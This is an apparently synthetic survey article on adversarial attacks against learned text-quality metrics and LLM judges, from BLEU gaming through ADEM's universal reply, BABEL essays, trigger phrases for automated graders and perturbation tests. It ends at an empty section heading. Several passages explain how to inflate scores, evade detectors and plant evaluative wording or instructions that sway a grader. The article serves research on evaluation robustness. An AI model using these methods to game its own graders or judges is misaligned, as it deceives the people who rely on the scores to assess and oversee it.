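# Adversarial attacks on learned text-quality metrics, from BLEURT and COMET to LLM judges

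## How learned metrics score a text, and what it means to fool one

An automatic text-quality metric is a program that scores generated text as a substitute for a human rating. Machine translation researchers have relied on such metrics since the early 2000s because developers change translation systems too often to pay people to reread the output each time. The early metrics counted matching words. Since about 2018, the strongest have been *learned metrics*, neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the rating of a new text. BLEURT and COMET, both published in 2020, are the best known. Since 2023, many developers have used an *LLM judge* for the same purpose. This is a general language model prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two.

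Each of these scorers can give a high score to a text that no reader would accept. An adversarial attack on a metric is a deliberate search for such texts, or for good texts that score badly.

Scoring a translation involves up to three texts. The *source* is the text to translate. The *hypothesis* is the system's output, which the metric scores. The *reference* is a human translation of the source, which the metric uses for comparison. The same terms apply to other tasks. In summarisation, the source is the article. For a chatbot, the source is the user's question, and there is usually no reference.

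### Word overlap, embeddings and probabilities

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, counts n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4 it computes a precision p_n: the share of the hypothesis's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word earns nothing. The score is then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

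where BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, with r the reference length and c the output length. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words it was sure of.

BLEU has no access to meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their own metric replaces exact matches with similarities between embeddings. An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents a piece of text, and BERT, a network that Google pre-trained to fill in missing words, produces one for each token (a word or part of a word) that depends on the words around it. BERTScore takes each reference token, finds the hypothesis token with the most similar vector, and averages those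 best similarities to get recall. The same procedure from hypothesis to reference gives precision:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ),  P = (1/|x̂|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ),  F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here the xᵢ are the reference vectors and the x̂ⱼ the hypothesis vectors, all of length 1. No human rating enters anywhere.

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version whose zero point is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, discuss a case in which other researchers distrusted BERTScore because a nonsensical output got 0.74. On the raw scale, 0.74 may well be a bad score. Readers can interpret a nonsense text's score only by comparing it with the scores that good and bad texts usually get.

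BARTScore, from Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, uses probabilities instead of similarities. BART is a network that generates one text from another, token by token, with a probability for each token. In the averaged form that *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes out, the score of a text y given a text x is

BARTScore = (1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

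with m the number of tokens in y. It is normally negative, and closer to zero is better. Yuan and colleagues use it in four ways: from source to hypothesis, from reference to hypothesis, from hypothesis to reference, and as the average of the last two. The assumption behind all of them is that a good hypothesis is easy to generate from the source or the reference, or makes the reference easy to generate. The converse needn't hold, since a text can be highly probable for reasons that have nothing to do with translation.

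### COMET, step by step

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built their metric at Unbabel, a translation company, and it takes all three texts as input.

1. A sentence encoder processes the source, the hypothesis and the reference separately. The encoder is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and it outputs a vector for every token at every one of its layers.
2. A pooling step mixes the layers with trainable weights into one vector per token, then averages over the tokens. Each text is now a single vector: s, h and r.
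3. COMET combines these into one long vector, [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and the bars mean the absolute difference, again number by number. If hypothesis and reference have identical embeddings, the last block is all zeros.
4. A feed-forward regressor, a small network on top, turns the long vector into one number.
5. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between that number and the human rating. During the first pass over the data the encoder stays fixed and only the regressor learns. After that, training adjusts the whole network, with smaller steps for the encoder so that it doesn't lose what it learned before.

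The regressor receives only averaged vectors, so two hypotheses with the same vector get the same score even if their meanings differ. The source also has less influence than one might expect, because its vector s appears only in combination with the hypothesis vector h. Rei and colleagues found that adding s on its own brought a negligible gain.

The human ratings came in several kinds. HTER measures how much editing a translation needs before it is acceptable. For MQM, annotators mark errors, which are weighted 1, 5 or 10 for minor, major or critical. For Direct Assessment (DA), they score a translation from 0 to 100. The first COMET paper trained regressors on HTER and MQM. It used DA only as rankings, for a variant trained to place the better of two translations closer to the source and reference than the worse one. Later that year Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Unbabel's Participation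 in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, trained a regressor directly on DA scores. DA remains the most abundant training data for neural metrics, according to Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. It comes mostly from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where people rate the outputs of competing systems, so the ratings cover little beyond the mistakes that real translation systems make.

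### How BLEURT differs

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) compares the hypothesis with a reference and does not use the source. BERT processes the two texts as one sequence, so each word's vector can depend on the words of both. A linear layer then turns one summary vector for the pair into the predicted rating.

Human ratings were scarce, typically a few thousand examples, so Sellam and colleagues added a stage of training on synthetic pairs before the training on human ratings. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered versions, some by masking words and having BERT fill them in, others by translating the segment into another language and back. They also dropped words at random, partly to prepare the metric for empty or truncated outputs. For each pair, the network learned to predict signals that a computer can produce automatically: the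 BLEU, ROUGE (another overlap metric) and BERTScore values, the probability that one sentence is a round-trip translation of the other, whether one entails or contradicts the other, and which method made the pair.

The synthetic stage raised average agreement with human ratings on the WMT 2017 data (Kendall's tau, explained below, times 100) from 59.8 to 62.5, compared with 32.4 for sentence-level BLEU. But every synthetic hypothesis was made from its own reference, so by design the pairs don't include a fluent sentence about something else entirely.

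### Scoring without a reference, and LLM judges

A *quality estimation* (QE) metric scores a translation against the source alone. Rei and colleagues made one for the WMT 2020 task by removing the reference from COMET's input and shrinking the regressor to fit. COMETkiwi is a later example. QE is convenient because most text that people want translated has no reference, but it leaves the metric with no input known to be a good translation.

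An LLM judge writes a verdict in response to a developer's prompt, which contains the task, the text and grading instructions. It needs no special regression layer or training on ratings of translations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes two modes. In *absolute scoring*, which the paper calls single answer grading, the judge grades one text. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either mode can include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Absolute scores can miss subtle differences and can shift when the judge model changes.

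In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. To correct for this, they asked the judge twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. Those are 2023 models, and people sometimes found the answers hard to tell apart.

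For an attacker, the bigger difference from COMET is the prompt. An LLM judge reads its instructions and the hypothesis as one stream of text, so the hypothesis can also contain instructions.

### Meta-evaluation and its blind spot

Researchers decide whether to trust a metric by *meta-evaluation*: they take texts with human ratings, run the metric on them, and measure the agreement. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares rank orders. Kendall's tau, in the version WMT used in 2019, works on pairs of hypotheses for the same source:

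τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair is concordant if the metric gives the higher score to the hypothesis that people rated higher. On English–German in 2019, BLEU reached 0.248 and the ranking version of COMET reached 0.427, which means BLEU put about 62% of pairs in the right order and COMET about 71%. These were the easier pairs, since WMT dropped those whose ratings differed by 25 points or less.

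LLM judges are usually evaluated by how often they agree with human preferences. Zheng and colleagues report over 80% agreement for GPT-4, about the same as between two humans. Some benchmarks for judges also use a model's preferences to decide which answer is correct. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses pairwise tests in which the correct choice is the response that humans or GPT-4 preferred.

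An invented example shows what agreement leaves out. The source is a German sentence about a train, and the reference translation is "The train to Bonn leaves at eight."

| Hypothesis | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn departs at eight. | 96 | 0.91 |
| The train for Bonn is leaving at eight. | 88 | 0.86 |
| The train to Bonn drives off at eight. | 70 | 0.78 |
| The train leaves at eight. | 50 | 0.66 |
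| The train to Bonn is eight. | 15 | 0.52 |
| Lovely Bonn lovely hotel yes lovely eight. | 0 | 0.94 |

The first five texts form ten pairs, all concordant, so tau is 1. The metric ranks the sixth text above all of them. You couldn't predict this from the first five rows, and a meta-evaluation that draws its texts from real translation systems would never include the sixth.

Including it wouldn't necessarily help. In this tiny set tau falls to 0.33, which anyone would notice. But if the same text were added to 999 ordinary translations that the metric ranks in perfect order, tau would fall only to 0.996. Correlation averages over all pairs, so it can stay high even when the metric fails on the one text an attacker needs.

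Zouhar and colleagues gave the 2022 version of COMET empty lines in place of English–German translations. COMET scored them well below a real system's translations, at 0.335 on average against 0.837, but under the DA guidelines an empty translation deserves 0. On Russian–English, 5 of 1,724 real translations scored below an empty line for the same source. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to COMET's training data, which probably contained no empty translations. That seems right, and the same is true of many other strange texts.

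### Kinds of failure, kinds of attack

*Score inflation* means that a bad text receives a high score, as in the last row of the table. The extreme cases involve *degenerate output*, text no reader would accept, such as a repetition, a copy of the source or an unrelated sentence. *Insensitivity* means that an added error barely lowers the score. For example, changing "eight" to "nine" in the first hypothesis might lower the score only from 0.91 to 0.90. Researchers look for this with a *perturbation test*, where they add a known error to a good text and check whether the score falls. *Over-penalisation* is the opposite fault, where a small change lowers the score more than people think it should, as in BLEU's treatment of "consumers prefer imported cars".

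A bad text can get a high score because someone altered it to fool the metric, or because a developer optimised a system on the metric. Zheng and colleagues tested deliberate alteration on LLM judges, using 23 chatbot answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list and put the rephrased copy before the original, which made the answer longer but added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. When a developer instead picks the translations that score best, or trains a translation system to raise its score, the output shifts towards whatever the metric overrates. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes texts found this way that BLEURT scores highly against any reference. Failures of this second kind are arguably more worrying for everyday use, since they need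 no attacker.

Attacks also differ in whether they can be reused. In a per-input attack, the attacker has to find a new alteration for each text, as with the padded lists. A *universal adversarial text* is a fixed text or added phrase that raises the score whatever the input. Zouhar and colleagues deliberately built a weak one. They trained a COMET model on translations that each began with a tag giving the year of the WMT data they came from, and ratings had been higher in 2021 than in 2019. Changing only the tag on the test translations from 2019 to 2021 raised their average score from 0.737 to 0.749.

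## 2002–2020: Gaming word-overlap metrics and the first trained scorers

BLEU rewards an output for containing the reference's n-grams, wherever they occur in it. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn calculated how many different outputs can get the same score this way.

In an invented example, the reference is "the police arrested the minister on Monday" and the hypothesis is "the police detained the minister on Monday". Both have seven words, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is (6/7 · 4/6 · 2/5 · 1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.49.

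| Hypothesis | Matching single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the police detained the minister on Monday | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.49 |
| the minister on Monday detained the police | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.49 |
| the minister on Monday helicopters the police | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.49 |

The reference doesn't contain "detained", so no matching n-gram includes that word. This splits the hypothesis into three blocks: "the police", "detained" and "the minister on Monday". Every match lies inside a block, so shuffling the blocks preserves all the matches, even if the new order says that the minister detained the police. Replacing "detained" with any other word that isn't in the reference also preserves them.

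In general, a hypothesis of k words with b matching pairs has k − b blocks, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. That gives six orders here. Callison-Burch and colleagues applied the formula to a real output with 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs and got 8! = 40,320. For some outputs of one of the best systems of 2005, the number exceeded 10^73. The number of possible orders shrinks as a translation gets closer to the reference.

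People won't find all of these variants equally good, so translations with equal BLEU scores must sometimes differ in quality. Callison-Burch and colleagues conceded that this was a theoretical point about artificial sentences. Their practical evidence came from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, in which the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had corrected that entry by hand, while the other six came from fully automatic systems of similar design. Among those six, BLEU explained 87% of the variance in adequacy ratings (how much of the meaning came through), but only 14% once the corrected entry was included. BLEU seems to have worked tolerably as long as no entry differed much from the rest.

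### Climbing towards a high BLEU score

Ten years later, in *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) searched for translations with very high BLEU scores, though not to discredit the metric. They had optimised BLEU directly in an earlier paper, *BLEU Is Not the Colour* (2014), to get high-quality translations for tuning a system's parameters.

The test set had 3,052 German sentences in 52 documents, and Moses, a standard translation system, produced the first English version. A second program then changed that version at random by retranslating a phrase, swapping two phrases, or moving a group of phrases. It kept a change only if the document's BLEU score against the reference went up. The search ran for about 33 million steps. It could use only phrases from Moses's phrase table, so it usually couldn't reproduce the reference.

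Mean BLEU per document, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 19.3 to 50.4. Smith and colleagues then compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the original Moses translation in 59 cases and the optimised one in 23, with 18 ties. The sample was small and they were judging their own experiment, but the optimised translations are bad enough that this hardly matters. For the reference "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system", the search produced "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". By optimising only for BLEU, the search reproduced the kind of shuffling described in 2006.

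When the search started from random phrases instead of the Moses output, it raised mean BLEU from 3.6 to 50.2, and the results read much the same. Smith and colleagues also tracked the translation system's own score for each version. That score includes a language model's estimate of how probable the English is, and on the Moses translations it fell as BLEU rose.

This attack is seriously limited because the search needs the reference at every step, and a rearrangement that matches one reference doesn't help with the next sentence. A developer who tunes a system on a test set has the references, but someone who submits a text for grading usually doesn't. Trained scorers removed this obstacle because an attacker can learn something about the scorer that holds for every input.

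### ADEM and the reply that suits every conversation

Lowe and colleagues introduced ADEM, the Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model, in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017). It scores a reply in a conversation from 1 to 5. Two good replies to the same message may share no words at all, which makes BLEU nearly useless for this task. ADEM instead turns the conversation so far, a human reference reply and the reply under test into vectors c, r and r̂, using a recurrent network (an older design than BERT that reads a text word by word). The score is

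score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

where training on human ratings sets the matrices M and N, and α and β are constants that keep the result in range. For a given conversation and reference, everything except r̂ is fixed, and the formula reduces to aᵀr̂ − b, with a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr)/β and b = α/β. The score therefore rises in a straight line as the reply's vector moves in the direction a.

In the original ADEM paper, Lowe and colleagues left one dialogue system's replies out of the training data. ADEM's scores for those replies had a rank correlation of 0.026 with human ratings, practically none. Correlations within a single system tend to be lower anyway, but this result suggests that ADEM had learned more about particular systems than about what makes a reply good.

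In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) took Twitter conversations whose human replies had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, altered the replies, and rescored them.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Share scoring above the original reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
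| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 38% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| The conversation so far, copied as the reply | 3.03 | not reported |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing a sentence made no difference to its score on average, and the reversed version beat the original about half the time. The reply in the last row, "Fantastic! How are you?", is more useful to an attacker. It is a universal adversarial text that needs no computation, and it outscored the real human reply in 87% of conversations. Its score of 3.18 out of 5 was more than one standard deviation above the average for the original replies, because ADEM's scores for those replies had a standard deviation of only 0.34.

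Lowe and colleagues had noticed the bunched scores themselves and blamed the training objective. Squared error penalises a badly wrong extreme prediction so heavily that the model stays near the average rating. Sai and colleagues blamed the multiplication in the formula, which in their analysis pushes all reply vectors towards the same direction. Across 200,000 replies, the mean cosine similarity between a reply's vector and the average vector was about 0.6, where 1 would mean that all of them point the same way. They didn't train a version without the multiplication, so their experiments can't separate the two causes. The training objective is probably enough to explain most of the bunching, since any scorer that predicts human ratings only weakly will minimise its squared error by predicting scores close to the average.

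Sai and colleagues also built a white-box attack, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internals. They worked backwards through the network to find a reply vector that would score between 4.6 and 4.9. There might be no sentence with that vector, so they searched 470,000 real Twitter replies for the 400 closest to it and kept the one that ADEM scored highest. This raised the average score to 3.62. Scoring all 470,000 replies and taking the best gave an average of 3.93. One of the replies found this way offered an autographed copy of something to someone getting over a cold. ADEM gave it 3.9 and a human gave it 1, while the original sympathetic reply got 2.9 from ADEM and 5 from the human. Over 250 samples, people gave the replies ADEM scored highest an average of 1.9.

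### Essays made of long words

Automated essay scoring is much older than ADEM, and the people being scored always had a reason to cheat. In the 1960s Ellis Page proposed scoring essays by measurable stand-ins for quality, such as the share of uncommon words. E-rater, the essay scorer of the American testing organisation ETS, still worked similarly in the 2010s, using linear regression to predict the score from features such as grammar errors, vocabulary and organisation.

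*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a 2001 ETS study in which Powers and colleagues invited experts to write essays that e-rater, an automated essay scorer, would misjudge. The experts found it easier to get an undeservedly high score than an undeservedly low one, and they could get a high one by repeating the same paragraphs.

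In 2014 Les Perelman, a critic of machine scoring at MIT, and three students wrote a program called BABEL that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. A typical sentence is "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), he reports submitting 38 such essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got the full 6. Length evidently helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman had reached that length by interleaving the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

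ETS responded with a detector, a classifier that Cahill and colleagues trained on e-rater's own features. It separated BABEL essays from real ones with 100% accuracy. On 434,656 real exam submissions it flagged only 76, all of which human graders had marked 1 or unscorable. Perelman objects that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't arise, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the detector to miss that.

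Perelman is right that the detector is narrow, and Cahill and colleagues themselves call BABEL only one type of gaming. It is less clear how much a student would gain from using long words. In another ETS study, Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman replies that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. Neither side tested the case in between, an ordinary essay in which a coached student uses as many long, rare words as they can remember.

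### Two words in front of a wrong answer

By 2020 the graders were neural networks too, and attackers could search for a phrase automatically. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing attacked a BERT model that compares a student's answer to a science question with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or contradictory. They adapted a 2019 method by Wallace and colleagues that starts with a meaningless phrase such as "the the the". At each step, the program uses the network's gradients to find vocabulary words likely to push a batch of answers towards the label the attacker wants, then tries combinations of the most promising ones.

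Filighera and colleagues ran the search on 1,227 wrong answers about electricity, then tested the resulting phrases on a separate collection, covering several sciences, that the grader had been trained on. An attacker would therefore not need the exam's own data. The best phrases had two words. Most began with a negative, such as "none would" or "none elsewhere", but Filighera and colleagues don't explain why.

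| Test answers | Wrong answers marked correct, no phrase | With the best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| New questions | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| New subject areas | 22.0% | 37.1% |

The phrase "nowhere changes" got a second copy of the grader, from another training run, to mark 50% of wrong answers to new questions correct. Filighera and colleagues conclude that a student could use this method to pass an exam with a 50% threshold without answering anything correctly. That is true on average, but the phrase accounts for only part of the result, because this copy accepted about 27% of wrong answers without it. Many of the answers that flipped also showed vague familiarity with the topic. On the first copy, a student who puts "none would" before every answer needs to get 20% of new questions right to reach the threshold. Without the phrase, the student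 would need about 31%, assuming the grader accepts every right answer. The two copies shared a design and training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the phrases would work on a different kind of grader.

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested graders of this type with generated adversarial answers in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* and called their vulnerability surprising.

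### Six words at the end of a speaking test

The most complete study of the period is Raina, Gales and Knill's *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems* (2020). Its target is a grader for a business English exam in which candidates talk about a topic for up to a minute. Speech recognition produces a transcript, BERT turns the words into vectors, and a network on top predicts a score from 0 to 6, with one point per proficiency level.

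Raina and colleagues assumed that a cheating candidate could obtain scores from the grader but couldn't see inside it. They wanted one phrase that anyone could memorise and say at the end of an answer, and they built it greedily:

1. Train a simple substitute grader and use it to pick the 100 words that raise its scores most.
2. Append each of these words in turn to the transcripts of 200 speakers and score them with the real grader.
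3. Keep the word with the highest total score, then repeat the second step to find the next word.

Finding a six-word phrase this way takes only 600 trials, while an exhaustive search over the same 100 words would take 100⁶, or a trillion. The greedy search may miss the best phrase, but on 202 new speakers, the six words it found raised the average score from 3.49 to 4.33, and twenty words raised it to about 5.7. Random words had no such effect. The phrase still added more than half a grade when placed at the beginning or in the middle of an answer. When Raina and colleagues tried it on other types of question, the gain was about half as large as in the original setting.

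Adding the six words cut the share of candidates scored within half a grade of the expert score from 59.9% to 27.2%, but lowered the correlation with the expert scores only from 0.749 to 0.700. A phrase that raises every score by a similar amount barely changes the ranking, so a meta-evaluation based on correlation would hardly have detected the attack.

The same phrase raised the score from an older type of grader, which used hand-designed text features, by only 0.14. Raina and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that treats an answer as suspect if the neural grader scores it far above the feature-based one. They compared it with three other detectors, which measured perplexity (high when a language model assigns a text low probability), how much the scores from ten copies of the neural grader differed, and whether the answer was off topic. The gap between graders worked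 best, with an F0.5 score of 0.8. F0.5 combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, because a false accusation harms an honest candidate. Perplexity and the differences among copies worked reasonably well, and the off-topic check did worst, since most of each answer was on topic.

It's a little impressive that perplexity worked at all, because the detector can't locate the phrase and has to average over the whole transcript. The average answer had 79 words, and the phrase had only six. But an attacker who knows about the detector can restrict the search to phrases that evade it. When Raina and colleagues allowed only phrases that passed the perplexity check, the average score still reached 4.22, preserving 87% of the original gain. Phrases that passed the comparison between graders reached 4.15. A stricter threshold would reduce these gains but also flag more honest candidates.

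By 2020, researchers knew that a fixed phrase can raise a trained scorer's grades across inputs. They also knew that checking for low-probability text can often detect the phrase, unless the attacker also optimises against that check. In 2024, Raina and Gales used the same greedy search again, this time against LLM judges.

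## 2020–2024: Putting known errors into texts to test neural metrics

Raina, Gales and Knill searched for words that raise a score. A perturbation test instead puts a known error into a good text and checks how the score changes. Because the tester knows exactly what was altered, a wrong score points to a particular fault in the metric, which a correlation with human ratings can't identify.

The easiest version only checks that the score falls at all. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, also measured how far it should fall. Fifteen annotators decided, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much each kind of change ought to move the score. Leiter and colleagues write the comparison as

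s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

where p is the original text, p̂ the altered one, h the human score and f the metric's score. Suppose people take off 6 points when "It will rain on Monday" becomes "It will not rain on Monday", and the metric takes off 1. Then s = −6 − (−1) = −5, and the negative sign means insensitivity. If a harmless synonym costs nothing with people but 2 points with the metric, s = 0 − (−2) = 2, which is over-penalisation. The formula needs both scores on a common scale, since a metric with a narrow range would otherwise look insensitive to everything, so Sai and colleagues normalised the scores first.

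They wrote 34 templates, each a rule for altering a text, for six tasks from translation to image captioning. Each template targets one of 18 criteria, such as fluency or correctness.

| Task | Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Jumbled words | We play badminton every evening. | We badminton every evening play. |
| All tasks | Synonym (the score should stay the same) | The mangoes are delicious. | The mangoes are tasty. |
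| Translation | Dropped words | I was being followed. | I followed. |
| Describing data | Changed number | The cricketer was born in 1990. | The cricketer was born in 1950. |

According to Leiter and colleagues' summary of the results, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore (another embedding metric) all misjudged negations and antonyms. BERTScore misjudges antonyms because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so BERT gives them similar vectors and BERTScore treats them as a close match. BLEURT's failure is more surprising, because its synthetic training stage included predicting whether one sentence contradicts another.

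Sai and colleagues also argued that one overall score can't cover all the criteria, since human ratings on different criteria often correlate weakly. A single score does less harm in translation than in most of the other tasks, because fluency and adequacy are more closely related there, with a correlation they cite as 0.69.

In 2022 Karpinska and colleagues published DEMETR, and Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou published ACES. Both are collections of translations with deliberate errors, arranged in contrastive pairs. A metric passes if it gives the better translation the higher score. People don't have to judge how large the drop in score should be, but the test can't detect over-penalisation, and a metric that deducts only a thousandth of a point for a reversed meaning still passes. ACES also provided early evidence that COMET doesn't reliably penalise a translation into the wrong language, a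 problem Zouhar and colleagues later measured in more detail.

### Errors that disappear in an average

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, put errors into a whole test set at a time. They used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. For each photograph, they treated one caption as a system's output and scored it against the other four. Then they replaced certain words throughout, in most cases with a placeholder for an unknown word.

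| Change | Share of words changed | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.95 | 0.551 |
| "people" replaced by the placeholder | 0.61% | 19.53 | 0.547 |
| "woman" replaced by "man" | 0.54% | 19.63 | 0.549 |
| "a" replaced by the placeholder | 16.7% | 9.20 | 0.480 |
| Random content words replaced by the placeholder | 16.7% | 13.63 | 0.413 |

Replacing "a" in the captions lowered BLEU more than replacing the same number of content words, probably because most reference captions contain an "a", so each replacement destroys a match, while many of the content words hadn't matched anything. BERTScore correctly fell further when the content words were replaced.

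Changing every "woman" to "man" in a set of captions lowered the average BERTScore by only 0.002, which Caglayan and colleagues present as a sign of insensitivity. Part of the reason is averaging. A caption has about ten words, so only about one in twenty mentions a woman, and the fall in those captions must be nearer 0.04. That is still small for an error anyone would notice, but a developer who looks only at the test-set average would miss the error with almost any metric, including a good one.

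Caglayan and colleagues then came closer to a real attack. They searched the training captions for the single sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if it were used as the output for every test item. For a set of 670 short videos, that sentence was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a state-of-the-art captioning system. BLEU was easy to exploit here because each video had up to 41 reference captions that the sentence could match.

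BERTScore also rated some of these sentences quite highly. As the caption for every clip in another video collection, "A man is working out in front of a group of people" scored 0.500, compared with 0.605 for a trained baseline system. These scores are rescaled, so an unrelated sentence should score around 0. The search had maximised BLEU, and one that maximised BERTScore might have found a higher-scoring sentence. Like the hill climbing on BLEU in 2016, the search needed the test set's references.

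### Truncation, repetition and misplaced errors

The broadest set of tests comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. For translation, they took 1,000 German sentences with two human translations each, and used one translation as the hypothesis and the other as the reference. They scored the intact hypotheses, then damaged them and scored them again. They ran similar tests on news summaries and Wikipedia paragraphs. A metric failed if the damaged texts scored no worse on average than the intact ones, or if more damage didn't lower the score further. The metrics passed most of the tests, but the failures are striking partly because the standard is lenient, since a fall of any size is enough to pass.

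*Position of the error.* MAUVE is a metric for open-ended writing that compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones. By default, it represents each text by the vector that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produces for the last token. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in paragraphs of roughly 256 tokens. This lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.005 when the random tokens were at the end of the paragraph, but only to 0.949 when they were at the start. GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby words, so the last token's vector contains little information about the opening. With RoBERTa instead, a variant of BERT that reads in both directions, random tokens at the start lowered the score from 0.969 to 0.037.

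*Truncation.* Cutting off the end of a text makes it ungrammatical and removes information, yet several metrics failed this test on longer texts, including BERTScore, BARTScore and the QE version of COMET. He and colleagues traced BERTScore's failure on summaries to its formula. As they cut more from the end, recall fell because the summary covered less of the reference, but precision rose, and F, which combines the two, didn't fall. They suspect that different people's summaries of an article are most alike in their opening sentences, so truncation removes the words least likely to match. Every metric passed on single-sentence translations, because the hypothesis and the reference differed by only a few words, which made a missing piece easy to detect.

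*Repetition.* He and colleagues copied the last four tokens of each text and appended the copy 10, 20 or 30 times. BARTScore's failure follows from its definition as an average log probability per token. Suppose the original has m tokens with an average of a, and the repeated tokens average b. With k copies the score is

(m·a + 4k·b) / (m + 4k)

which approaches b as k grows. A language model finds repeated text increasingly easy to predict, so b is usually higher than a. For a text of 20 tokens with a = −2.5 and b = −0.5, ten copies raise the score from −2.5 to about −1.17. In the experiment on summaries, thirty copies raised BARTScore from −2.72 to −1.45 in the direction from reference to hypothesis. In the opposite direction the score hardly moved, because BART then has to generate the reference and the repetitions are only part of its input.

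BLEURT's scores were more sensible, though not entirely so. Ten copies lowered its average score on translations from 0.716 to 0.666, but thirty copies lowered it only to 0.689.

The QE version of COMET scored untranslated copies of the German source sentences higher on average than the human translations, at 0.126 versus 0.114. Its encoder is multilingual and the metric doesn't check which language the hypothesis is in, so a copy looks like a perfect match for the source. The version with a reference correctly scored the copies far lower than the human translations, at −0.079 versus 0.531.

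COMET's QE version also failed a test in which RoBERTa, without access to the source, replaced random words in a translation one after another. In one human translation, two political parties had "blamed the State government for shared responsibility". After the replacements, it read "Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure", and its score rose by 19%.

The oddest failure involved UniEval, a metric that asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. He and colleagues replaced the summary with a short text stating that the answer was yes and that this was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. It scored 0.905 overall, compared with 0.864 for the human summaries. UniEval's developers hadn't trained it to follow instructions, and following instructions doesn't seem to fully explain the result. A text stating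 that the summary was *not* coherent, consistent or relevant still scored 0.813, while a real summary of a different article scored 0.563. Much of the effect apparently came from the vocabulary of evaluation, whether the verdict was positive or negative. ROUGE, which counts word overlap, would have exposed the text with the positive verdict, on which it dropped from 0.286 to 0.126.

### What a passed test rules out

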